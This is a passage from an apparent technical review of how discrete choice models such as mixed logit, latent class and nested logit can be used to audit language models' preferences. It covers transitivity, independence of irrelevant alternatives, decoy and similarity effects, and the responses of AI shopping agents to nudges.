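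Averaging over all instructions left no cycles among the 20 systems, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo as judge split evenly between its own answers and GPT-4o's, yet it preferred its own answers to Claude 3 Opus's 72 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's to Claude's only 68 per cent of the time. If GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were equally good, a single-utility model would require those two rates to be equal. Whether these figures break the strong rule depends on rounding. If GPT-4 Turbo's answers actually beat GPT-4o's 50.1 per cent of the time, the figures are consistent with the rule.

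Even such small inconsistencies affect rankings made by comparing every system with one baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn, only four systems kept the same rank throughout.

Changing the prompt did little to help. Giving the judge a checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking it to reason first reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties made both worse. *ELSPR* (2025), a later study of the same problem, also describes the improvement from changing the prompt as limited.

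## Heterogeneity, mixed logit and latent classes

A mixture of rankings can explain cycles that no single-utility model allows, but an auditor who suspects a mixture still has to estimate it. The standard tool is the mixed logit. In an ordinary logit, every chooser puts the same weight on fare and the same weight on travel time. In 1980 Boyd and Mellman, and Cardell and Dunbar, who were modelling the demand for cars, let the weights differ between buyers. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, write the resulting probability as an average of logits:

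P(i) = ∫ L(i; β) f(β) dβ

L(i; β) = exp(β·x(i)) / Σ exp(β·x(j))

x(i) lists the attributes of option i, β is a set of weights, and the weighted sum β·x(i) is the option's utility. The function f describes how common each set of weights is. If f is a normal distribution, the researcher estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single number. The average over reasoning traces described earlier has the same form, with traces in place of buyers.

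The integral usually has no exact solution, so a computer approximates it with random draws:

1. It starts from a guess at the means and standard deviations and draws several hundred sets of weights from that distribution.
2. For each chooser, it calculates the logit probability of the observed choices under every draw and averages the results.
3. It adds up the logarithms of these averages over all choosers, which gives the simulated log-likelihood.
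4. It adjusts the means and standard deviations and repeats the calculation until the total stops rising.

Too few draws bias the estimates, because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average.

### What the approximation theorem promises

McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. With three options, for example, a random utility model specifies how often each of the six possible rankings applies. If the options score 20, 10 and 0 in the order of one ranking, a chooser with ordinary logit noise takes the highest-ranked option on any menu more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Mixing six such logits, one for each ranking, in the model's proportions therefore reproduces its choice probabilities almost exactly.

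This flexibility makes a good fit weak evidence about the chooser. A flexible enough mixed logit can fail only where every random utility model fails, for example when choices violate the triangle inequality. McFadden and Train point out that their theorem does not show which distribution to use or how many terms to include, and that several specifications may fit the data equally well.

The theorem lets the researcher add squares, products and other functions of the attributes, but many applied models use only the raw attributes. Chang, Narita and Saito (2022) worked out in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* when such a model can match every random utility model across different menus. In general, the number of attributes must be at least the number of options minus one.

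Suppose three hotel rooms differ only in price, at HK$1,600, HK$2,400 and HK$3,200. Each guest has their own weight on price, and the researcher adds a constant for each room. Whatever a guest's weight, the middle room's utility differs from the average of the other two by the same amount. If that amount is positive, no guest ranks the middle room last, and if it is negative, no guest ranks it first, apart from noise. The model therefore can't describe a population in which some guests look for the middle price and others avoid it. Adding squared price as a second attribute solves the problem. The 2026 version of *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* tests for this limitation using sales of four DVDs with two attributes and finds that the model can't produce half of all possible rankings. An audit that describes four or more portfolios only by return and risk would have the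 same limitation.

### Latent classes and repeated choices

If only a few sets of weights are possible, the integral becomes a sum, and the mixed logit becomes a latent class model:

P(i) = Σ π(c) L(i; β(c))

Here π(c) is the share of choosers in class c. *MixDPO* (2026) mentions latent classes and mixtures of normals as ways to capture separate groups of preferences that a single normal distribution would merge. The shares can also depend on personal characteristics, as in *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models* (2025), where a second logit uses them to predict class membership. For a language model, an auditor could use the language or topic of the prompt instead.

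Estimating the classes is much easier when each person makes several choices. Suppose half of all commuters take the train on 90 per cent of days and the other half on 10 per cent. A survey covering one day per person would find that 50 per cent took the train, but it would find the same if every commuter tossed a coin each morning. A survey covering five days can distinguish the two cases, because 59 per cent of people make the same choice every day if there are two classes, compared with 6 per cent if everyone tosses a coin. It also helps identify each person's class. Someone who took the train on four of the five days is 729 times as likely to belong to the first class as to the second.

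In the formula for repeated choices, the logit probabilities are multiplied inside the integral, because one person keeps the same weights throughout:

P(all T choices) = ∫ L₁(β) · L₂(β) · … · L_T(β) f(β) dβ

If the chooser drew new weights before every choice, the probability of the whole sequence of choices would be a product of separate integrals, one for each choice. Five choices by one chooser would then provide no more information about the classes than one choice by each of five different choosers.

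### What plays the part of the person?

Every new conversation with a language model starts from the same parameters, so an auditor has to decide what counts as a person. A persona, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a language or a dated version of the model can each serve as the person, because the auditor can hold it fixed over many questions. The model might also adopt one of several modes at random on each call. Such a mode would last for one conversation at most, and the auditor could not choose to return to it.

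In their paper on AI shoppers, Reusens and colleagues attribute variety in agents' choices to differences between models and between user profiles, and to higher temperatures. Within one prompt, though, a higher temperature changes the scale but not the relative weights. The researchers also expect agents to choose more alike than people do, because developers train models on largely overlapping text.

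Personas can change the weights enormously. In the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues, GPT-4o's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$1,349 with no information about the user, HK$160 for a student on a tight budget, and HK$12,730 for someone on a company-funded business trip. Like Gemini's even larger figure, the last one comes mostly from the formula. Human guests in the earlier study varied much less, with business travellers willing to pay HK$513 and leisure travellers HK$411. Part of this difference between GPT-4o and people comes from the prompts, which described an extreme student and an extreme business traveller.

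Longer and more realistic profiles have the opposite problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a simulated copy of each participant by putting that person's answers to more than 500 questions into the prompt. They then gave the people and the copies the same 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their copy's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures whether the copies differ from one another as the people do.

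| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the copies' gain in accuracy over random answers comes from the model itself, not from information about the person. The copies' answers also varied less than people's. The variation estimated by a mixed logit fitted to such copies would therefore be a poor guide to how much the people differ.

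### Can one model in one setting be a mixture?

Reusens and colleagues decided that a mixed logit was not warranted for their hotel-choice data. They fitted each model separately under one prompt configuration, so they had no population of travellers with different tastes. In their view, each answer is an independent draw from a single distribution, and variation between answers is sampling noise rather than stable differences between agents.

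Chawla and colleagues argue that one model can contain several orderings. Language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, then from feedback by many annotators who may apply different standards. They therefore picture a model as a "parliament of thoughts" whose members take turns answering.

Reusens and colleagues are right that the answers don't come from a lasting person, but independent draws from one distribution can still come from a mixture. If a model picks one of two rankings at random on every call, its answers are independent and identically distributed, but they follow an average of two logits, which is generally not a logit. Whether this matters in the hotel study depends on how well one logit fits. On a scale from 0 (no better than a constant) to 1 (perfect), the fit was 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.80 for GPT-4o, which leaves little for a second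 ranking to explain. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.63, and the shortfall could come from a second ranking, position bias or a badly chosen utility function.

The argument against mixed logit also applies only when the answers come from a single setting. An auditor who pools answers from many personas or languages has a population, and can fit a mixed logit for the usual reasons.

### The components that Chawla and colleagues found

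Their model is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. For each question it draws component k with probability π(k), then applies that component's own scores and its own rate of random guessing. They allowed up to five components and used a prior that favours few. To summarise the result, they calculate an effective number of components:

exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k))

Two equally common components give 2, and a split of 90 to 10 gives about 1.4. The table shows the estimates, and a dagger marks those for which the fitting algorithm converged poorly.

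| Respondent | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
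| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

People's answers to the Moral Machine split into three components. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, is a preference for sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second, with 26 per cent, is a preference for sparing doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third has no clear relation to either. Gemma 4 31B has only one component, which resembles the largest human one (correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B's components match neither of the two main human ones, and its overall ranking barely correlates with Gemma 4 31B's (0.06).

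To check that the extra components were not just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues left out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. On jokes and city populations, the gain was small or absent. They attribute this to the answers on those two tasks being close to a single ordering, but by their own estimates five of the seven models have clearly more than one effective component on jokes, and four do on city populations. The extra components add little to prediction in those cases, which is a reason to doubt those components.

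Comparing models component by component can change which ones look similar. On the Moral Machine, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings, although some of their components differ. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar overall rankings but share some similar components. Some of these matches may be due to chance, because two models with four or five components each have up to 25 pairs to compare.

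### How far to trust the component counts

Chawla and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with known components. They report that it works for up to four components and degrades at five, although the simulations they describe used one, two, three and five. With five, it recovered the order of the scores better than their exact values and underestimated the guessing rates. It also failed when guessing dominated or when many components resembled one another. DeepSeek's count of 4.89 on the Moral Machine and OLMo's 4.86 on city populations are close to the maximum of five, where recovery is weakest. The cap may also hold these estimates down. DeepSeek's 95 per cent interval, 4.86 to 4.91, is very narrow, but it depends on the model being correct.

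The component counts also don't track the inconsistencies that the mixture is supposed to explain. In eight of the 28 model-task combinations, the fit found only one component even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ordering. The clearest example is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had a count of 1.00 despite some of the largest violations in the study. A single component always satisfies strong transitivity, so something other than a mixture of orderings, such as position bias or correlated noise, must cause the violations in these eight cases. It could contribute in the other cases too.

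Some components may reflect differences between the four prompt wordings, because the fit pools them. If a model ranked jokes differently when told it was a professional comedian, the mixture could represent this as a second ordering. Chawla and colleagues ran their transitivity test within each wording, but they don't report fitting the mixture that way.

The results on factual questions show that several components need not mean several values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but among the 50 cities it is 41st by population in DeepSeek's dominant component and third in two others, which have weights of 29 and 12 per cent. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and contrast it with conflicting values on moral questions. That reading is plausible, but it depends on the subject of the questions, because the statistical output looks the same in both cases.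 A single component isn't proof of knowledge either. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model with no knowledge of half-lives may settle on one uninformative ranking.

### Why pairwise data cannot separate polarisation from indifference

Suppose one model follows the ranking ABC on half of all calls and CBA on the other half. The two rankings disagree on every pair, so each option wins half the time. A second model follows each of the six possible rankings equally often. In any pair, each option ranks higher in three of the six, so again each wins half the time. A third model chooses between the two options at random, with equal probability, on every question. The first model is polarised and the third is indifferent, but we could not tell any of the three apart by asking separate pairwise questions, however many we asked.

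| Observation | ABC and CBA | All six rankings | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any option wins a separate pairwise question | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B wins on a menu of all three | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Same answer to "A or B?" twice under one draw | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "A or B?" and "B or C?" under one draw both favour the earlier letter, or both the later | 100% | 33% | 50% |

The last two rows require both answers to come from the same draw of the ranking. Mao and Wu (2020) showed in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* that, without noise, an auditor needs groups of ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 pairwise answers from the same draw to recover any mixture of k rankings, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two answers per draw are enough for two or three rankings, and three are enough for four to seven.

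Chawla and colleagues use only the number of times each option beat each other option, with every answer from a separate call. They can still estimate a mixture because they assume that each component has the Bradley-Terry form. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that with two such components and at least five options, exact pairwise probabilities determine both sets of scores in almost all cases. One exception is perfect polarisation, where the two components are equally common and the second reverses every score of the first. When one component gives a win rate of p, the other gives 1 − p, so the average is one half whatever the scores are.

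Cases close to the exception are solvable in principle but need a lot of data. Suppose two components are split 55 to 45, and A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0 in the first and 0, 1 and 2 in the second. A then beats B 52.3 per cent of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits both rates predicts that A beats C 54.6 per cent of the time, while the true rate is 53.8. Even if the other two rates were known exactly, it would take about 15,000 questions comparing A with C for this difference to reach twice its standard error. Zhang and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover five components with separate guessing rates.

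### Data that would settle the question

Forced choice can hide the fact that a respondent has no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50-50 rate fits equally well with pure noise, a lasting split between respondents, or hidden non-answers from respondents who would have abstained. To measure both the split and the non-answers, an auditor needs repeated answers from the same respondents and data from questions that allow them to abstain.

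They measure the lasting split by τ, the variance between respondents of their average answer, where a choice of one option counts as +1 and the other as −1. It follows from two disagreement rates:

τ/2 = (disagreement between different respondents) − (disagreement of respondents with themselves)

Personas can serve as the respondents. Suppose an auditor draws personas at random and puts the same question to each one twice, in separate conversations. If two different personas disagree 50 per cent of the time but the same persona gives two different answers only 18 per cent of the time, τ is 0.64. These figures would arise if half the personas chose the first option 90 per cent of the time and the other half chose it 10 per cent of the time. Here τ measures differences between personas, but not modes that the model adopts without a persona.

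If the mode is drawn anew on each call, answers from separate conversations may come from different modes. Asking several questions in one conversation may keep the mode fixed, but the first answer can then influence the second. If the model makes its first choice at random and then stays consistent with it, the answers will look like a stable ranking. To avoid this, an auditor can ask the model to describe how it will approach such choices, then continue from that description in a separate copy of the conversation for each question, so that no copy contains another's answer.

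Asking for a full ranking in one reply also yields many comparisons from the same draw. Zhang and colleagues showed that full rankings of four options are enough to identify almost all mixtures of two Plackett-Luce components. But a written ranking can't contain a cycle, so the format imposes the consistency that the auditor may want to test.

### Averages that hide a minority

Suppose a model picks a harmful option 98 per cent of the time in a tenth of contexts and almost never in the rest, so its overall rate is about 10 per cent. A logit with one fixed score per option would give it the same utilities as a model that picks the harmful option 10 per cent of the time in every context.

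If each user stays in one context and asks ten questions, the uniform model gives at least one harmful answer to 65 per cent of users, but rarely gives anyone more than three. The other model gives harmful answers to only about one user in eight, but most of those users get harmful answers to almost every question.

They also respond differently to a correction. Suppose the log-odds of the harmful choice are +4 in the bad contexts and −6 elsewhere, and further training lowers them by 1 everywhere. A single logit fitted to the average predicts that the harmful rate will fall from 10 to 3.9 per cent. The actual rate falls only to 9.6 per cent, because the model still makes the harmful choice 95 per cent of the time in the bad contexts.

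If one context in ten is bad, an auditor who asks a thousand questions in one randomly chosen context has a 90 per cent chance of missing the bad contexts. Testing 29 random contexts reduces that chance to about 5 per cent. If one context in a hundred were bad, the auditor would need to test 299 to reduce it to the same level.

A mixed logit can represent this variation, but the assumed distribution affects how much of the tail it captures. Across contexts, the log-odds in the example have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 3. A normal distribution with those values implies that the model favours the harmful option in 4.8 per cent of contexts, less than half the true share. A model with two latent classes would fit exactly, provided the auditor sampled enough contexts to include some of the bad ones and recorded the context of each answer.

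## Context effects and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

An auditor who has fitted utilities to a language model's choices between pairs of options may want to predict its choice from a longer list. The auditor can do this with a logit because it assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are offered.

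The economist Gerard Debreu published a counterexample to IIA in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. He used one recording of a Debussy quartet and two of the same Beethoven symphony, but transport economists use buses. Suppose a commuter drives on half of all days and takes a blue bus on the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour, so the commuter has no reason to favour either bus. IIA keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1, so each of the three options must get a third, and driving falls from 50 to 33 per cent. One would expect driving to stay at 50 per cent and each bus to get 25.

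The logit goes wrong because it gives each bus an independent error. A commuter who dislikes the blue bus on a given day will dislike the red bus about as much, so the two errors should be almost the same.

### Nested and mixed logit

McFadden's nested logit puts similar options into groups, called nests, and lets the errors within a nest be correlated. With the buses in one nest and the car on its own,

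P(any bus) = B^λ / (B^λ + exp(V(car)))

Here B is the sum of exp(V/λ) over the buses, and λ lies between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 gives the ordinary logit, and values closer to 0 make the errors of the buses more alike. If all three utilities are 0, the car's choice probability is 33 per cent when λ is 1, 41 per cent when it is 0.5, and close to 50 per cent when it is near 0. IIA still holds between options in the same nest. The researcher has to decide which options to put in each nest.

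A mixed logit relaxes IIA by letting tastes vary. Suppose half of all commuters choose the car over a single bus 90 per cent of the time, and the other half do so 10 per cent of the time. Adding the red bus lowers the first group's rate of driving to 9/11 and the second group's to 1/19, for an average of 44 per cent. The population violates IIA even though each group obeys it. The same can happen when an auditor averages a language model's choices over its reasoning traces.

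### Three context effects, and a rule for all random utility models

Experiments with people have found three ways a new option can change the odds of choosing one existing option over another. Suppose a shop sells television A, with a quality rating of 60 and a price of $300, and television B, with a rating of 80 and a price of $500.

| New television | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 79, $490: nearly the same as B | Similarity (Tversky, 1972) | It takes most of its customers from B |
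| Rating 75, $550: worse than B in both respects, but better than A in quality | Attraction (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) | B gains on A |
| Rating 95, $750: more extreme than B | Compromise (Simonson, 1989) | B gains on A, because it is now in the middle |

The new television in the second row is called a decoy, and B is its target.

All three effects break IIA, but only some versions break regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another. Every random utility model obeys regularity. If B has the highest realised utility on the longer menu, it also has the highest on the shorter one, so it can't be chosen more often from the longer menu. This holds for correlated errors, unequal variances and mixtures of rankings, provided the utilities don't depend on the menu.

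A random utility model also limits how much a new option can change the probabilities of the existing ones. None of them can rise, and together they fall by exactly the new option's probability. If a chooser picks the new option once in a thousand times, adding it can't lower any other option's probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Suppose products A and B each sell to half of all customers. If adding a decoy changes the shares to 40 per cent for A, 55 for B and 5 for the decoy, B's share has risen, which no random utility model can explain. If the shares become 38, 48 and 14, the ratio of B's share to A's has risen, which violates IIA, but a mixture of rankings could produce these shares. Readers can't distinguish the two cases if a study reports only the ratio between A and B.

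| Model | Can a new option change the odds between two others? | Can two similar options share one option's customers? | Can a new option raise another's own share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | No | No | No |
| Nested logit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixed logit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elimination by aspects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Universal logit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, the chooser picks a desirable feature at random, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. The two buses share every feature that sets them apart from the car, so they stay in or drop out together.

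### Utilities that depend on the menu

McFadden's universal logit keeps the logit formula but gives each option a separate utility on every menu. It can reproduce any choice probabilities, because one can set each utility to the logarithm of the observed probability. For the same reason, it cannot predict choices from a menu that nobody has tried.

Researchers make context-dependent utility models more useful by splitting each option's utility into parts. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the option's own utility, then adds a term for each other option on the menu, a term for each pair of other options, and so on. In the attraction effect, the decoy adds a positive term to the target's utility. In the similarity effect, a near-copy adds a negative term, and in the compromise effect, the two extremes together add a positive term to the option between them. With ten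 options, the full model has 5,120 terms. Keeping only the options' own utilities and the effects of single other options cuts this to 100, but the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* would still need 250,000. *DeepHalo* reduces the number by computing the terms from the options' features with a neural network, whose depth limits how many options can interact at once.

In these models, an option's utility depends on the other options on the menu. B might be worth more than A on one menu and less on another, so there is no single ranking or exchange rate to report.

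A chooser can also show the attraction effect without changing how it weighs the attributes. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives this result from a model in which choice depends on the options' ranks on each attribute. As a simple illustration, suppose a television scores 0.6 for each rival it beats on price and 0.4 for each rival it beats on quality. Between A and B, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. When the decoy is added, A beats two rivals on price and none on quality, for a score of 1.2. B beats one on price and two on quality, for a score of 1.4, so B wins.

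### A pre-registered test of Jev

Language models can change their answers when an option that they almost never choose is added or removed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), an audit based on an international values survey, gives the example of a question about how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might put 84 per cent on "very important" and 7 per cent on "not very important". Removing that rarely chosen answer might change these figures to 75 and 15 per cent. Adding it back would then raise "very important" by nine points, which would violate regularity.

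Rajput and colleagues measured such shifts systematically in Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis in advance, then made 299,463 calls. Jev had to sort messages from bank customers and requests to a digital assistant by intent, and news articles by topic. For each text, they asked Jev to choose between the correct label and the wrong label it rated highest. They then added a third label and measured how far the log-odds between the first two moved, averaging over both orders of the original pair. They analysed these shifts for the 647 texts on which both labels had received a probability of at least 5 per cent.

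The next table gives the typical size of the shift in nats, where one nat is a change of 1 in the log-odds. These figures exclude Jev's run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17 nats.

| Added label | Shift, banking messages | Shift, assistant requests | Average shift towards the correct label | Probability taken by the added label (banking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated field | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
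| Random label from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 10.4% |

A shift of 0.3 nats would move a probability of 70 per cent to about 63 or 76 per cent, which rarely changes the decision. Adding a label other than the paraphrase changed Jev's top choice on 5 to 6 per cent of all banking messages, and accuracy hardly changed.

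The label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which is the similarity effect. The label similar to the correct answer had no clear effect. Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev shows the similarity effect but not the attraction effect. However, a similar label isn't strictly a decoy, because it isn't worse in every respect than the label it resembles. They leave a test with true decoys to future work.

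They also leave a test of regularity to future work, but their figures are already evidence against regularity. A shift of 0.2 nats changes an even split by five percentage points and a 90–10 split by about two. If the added label takes only a tenth of a point, one of the original two must have gained probability, which regularity forbids. Jev rounds to the nearest hundredth, which could hide up to half a point for the added label, but that is still too little to account for the shift. Therefore, no random utility model with fixed utilities can describe Jev's probabilities on such texts, however correlated its errors are.

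The shift grew as Rajput and colleagues padded the list with labels from other fields, from 0.26 nats with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of one nat would lower a probability of 70 per cent to about 46 per cent or raise it to about 86 per cent. At 255 options, the added labels received 6.8 per cent of the probability, and accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent. Padding with labels from the same field did less harm. Packing up to 128 unrelated questions into one call left the answers unchanged, so the effect comes from a question's own options rather than the length of the request.

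Two local models help to explain where the context effect comes from. Kev-4B scores each label separately and then rescales the scores to sum to 1, and adding a label shifted its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. A small Qwen model received the whole list in its prompt, and its log-odds shifted by 0.70 to 1.10 nats. Jev's shifts lie between theirs, and Rajput and colleagues suggest that it also processes the options together. But obeying IIA didn't make Kev-4B a better classifier. Because it scores labels separately, every irrelevant label gets a share of the probability. With 255 options from other fields, its accuracy on contested texts fell from 74.7 to 57.8 per cent, while Jev's fell from 72.9 to 62.7 per cent.

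### The clone test

The paraphrase in this experiment is a near-duplicate of the wrong label, like the red bus in the red bus/blue bus problem. When the original wrong label was the only alternative, Jev gave the correct label an average of 65.6 per cent on the contested texts. Luce's axiom and elimination by aspects predict different effects from adding an exact copy of the wrong label.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
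|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's axiom | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

Jev's correct label kept nearly all of its probability, as it should in the red bus problem. But the paraphrase took only about a third of the probability that the two wrong labels shared, whereas elimination by aspects predicts half. Under the rules they set in advance, Rajput and colleagues count this result as intermediate between the two theories.

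The unequal split is weaker evidence than the small change in the correct label's share, because a paraphrase may describe the category less well than the original label. A nested logit with a λ of about 0.17 and a lower utility for the paraphrase reproduces Jev's averages, so they rule out the plain logit but not random utility models in general. The evidence against the wider class comes from the labels that received almost no probability.

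### Asking about each option separately

Rajput and colleagues also tried replacing each choice with a series of yes/no questions, one per label, which nearly removed the problem. Adding up to 126 other labels shifted the ratio between two labels' "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 nats.

Picking the label with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3 per cent by the yes/no method and 84.9 per cent by choice. Ties explain little of this gap. Reading the alternatives together seems to help Jev choose, although it also makes the scores depend on the list. Rajput and colleagues recommend using the list to pick an answer and the yes/no questions to get scores that are comparable across lists.

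Their results come from one version of one model, on tasks with correct answers. Whether yes/no questions work as well for preferences is unknown. A language model might approve of every option on a list of good outcomes, and its answers would then reveal little about how it ranks them.

### A worse portfolio that changes the odds

Buchanan and Foster tested IIA on preferences, by adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both of the original two. If D is the resulting change in the log-odds of the original pair, their index is

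I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

The table lists the index for all twelve models, with the same rough conversions into log-odds and percentage points of return as in the earlier comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4.

| Model | IIA index | Shift in log-odds | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
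| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.50 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.50 | 1.10 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 1.63 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.32 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 1.73 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.12 | 2.73 | 1.8 |

The model's preference between the portfolios can stay the same even when the index is low. It reverses only when the shift is larger than the original gap and in the opposite direction, which mostly happens when the model was nearly indifferent.

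Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position also makes the odds unstable, and write that the IIA scores "covary strongly" with the scores for treating identical portfolios alike. But the correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores zero on identical portfolios and 0.80 on IIA, while Gemma 2 9B scores 0.80 on identical portfolios and 0.33 on IIA. Noise may also lower the IIA scores of the models whose probabilities they had to estimate from repeated answers.

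### Decoys in language models

The added portfolio was worse than both of the others, so it couldn't favour one of them as a decoy does. Early studies with true decoys found that they affected language models as they affect people. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tested language models with the design that Huber and colleagues had used on people, in which products are described by price and quality. It linked biases of this kind to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates. Adding a candidate who was worse than only one of the finalists made the models more likely to hire that finalist. The effect depended on the decoy's exact qualifications, and an initial test in which GPT-4 chose between mechanical engineers found no effect.

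A newer experiment by Peng and colleagues found the opposite. They asked 501 people to make three hypothetical purchases of printers, televisions or telephone plans. One purchase offered two options, and the other two added a third. They gave the same tasks to a simulated copy of each person. The people showed the attraction effect, but the copies did not. The people showed no compromise effect overall, although the more attentive ones did. The copies showed a significant compromise effect in reverse.

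The presence of published experiments in training data could explain part of the conflict. Peng and colleagues wrote new product descriptions that can't have been in the underlying model's training data. In a separate study of default options, they compared a famous organ donation question with a modified question about green energy. On the famous question, the copies followed the default strongly and the people did not. On the modified question, the people followed the default, but the copies showed no significant effect. A model that shows a well-known bias on a well-known question may therefore be reproducing results from its training data. Differences between the models and tasks in the decoy studies could also explain some of the conflict. Even without a decoy, the simulated shoppers chose the target much more often than people did, which left less room for a decoy to increase the target's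 share.

### Cues and nudges

A label such as "best seller" changes how an option looks without changing the menu. A logit model can represent the label as another attribute with its own weight, so a large response to it doesn't by itself violate IIA or regularity.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose which of two products to buy, in more than 80,000 trials. In some trials they added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product's page. They also gave the same pairs to 30 people. The added text made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose that product. The effect was 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 13 for GPT-5 and 8 for o3.

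The paper says the models were more susceptible than people on every dimension. The difference is clearest for customer ratings, where a higher rating added 81 points for o4-mini and 5 for people. But nine of the 17 models responded less to the added text than people did. The most striking figures, such as 62 points for GPT-4o, come from pairs with matched ratings and prices, which the human participants never saw. The most effective line said a product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. Following that advice is reasonable for a shopper who knows little else about two similar products.

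*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether cues affect language models as they do people. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Some prompts described the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was described as a treat, on average more than twice as often.

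Sun and colleagues tested the theory that a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality. They varied prices and descriptions slightly and measured how the token scores responded. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Chance alone would give 25 per cent if the two changes were independent and each equally likely to go either way. Choices similar to people's therefore didn't come from similar changes in the weight given to price and quality. However, the study took its human pattern from earlier research and did not ask people the same questions.

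Neither a larger model nor reasoning reliably reduced these effects. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive to the cues as Gemma 3 4B, and reasoning made two of the four Qwen models more sensitive. Cues in earlier questions also affected later answers. After eight examples that described other products as treats, seven models chose the premium version of a new product 74 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent after eight routine purchases. An auditor who puts many questions in one conversation could create such an effect by accident.

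### From pairs to longer menus

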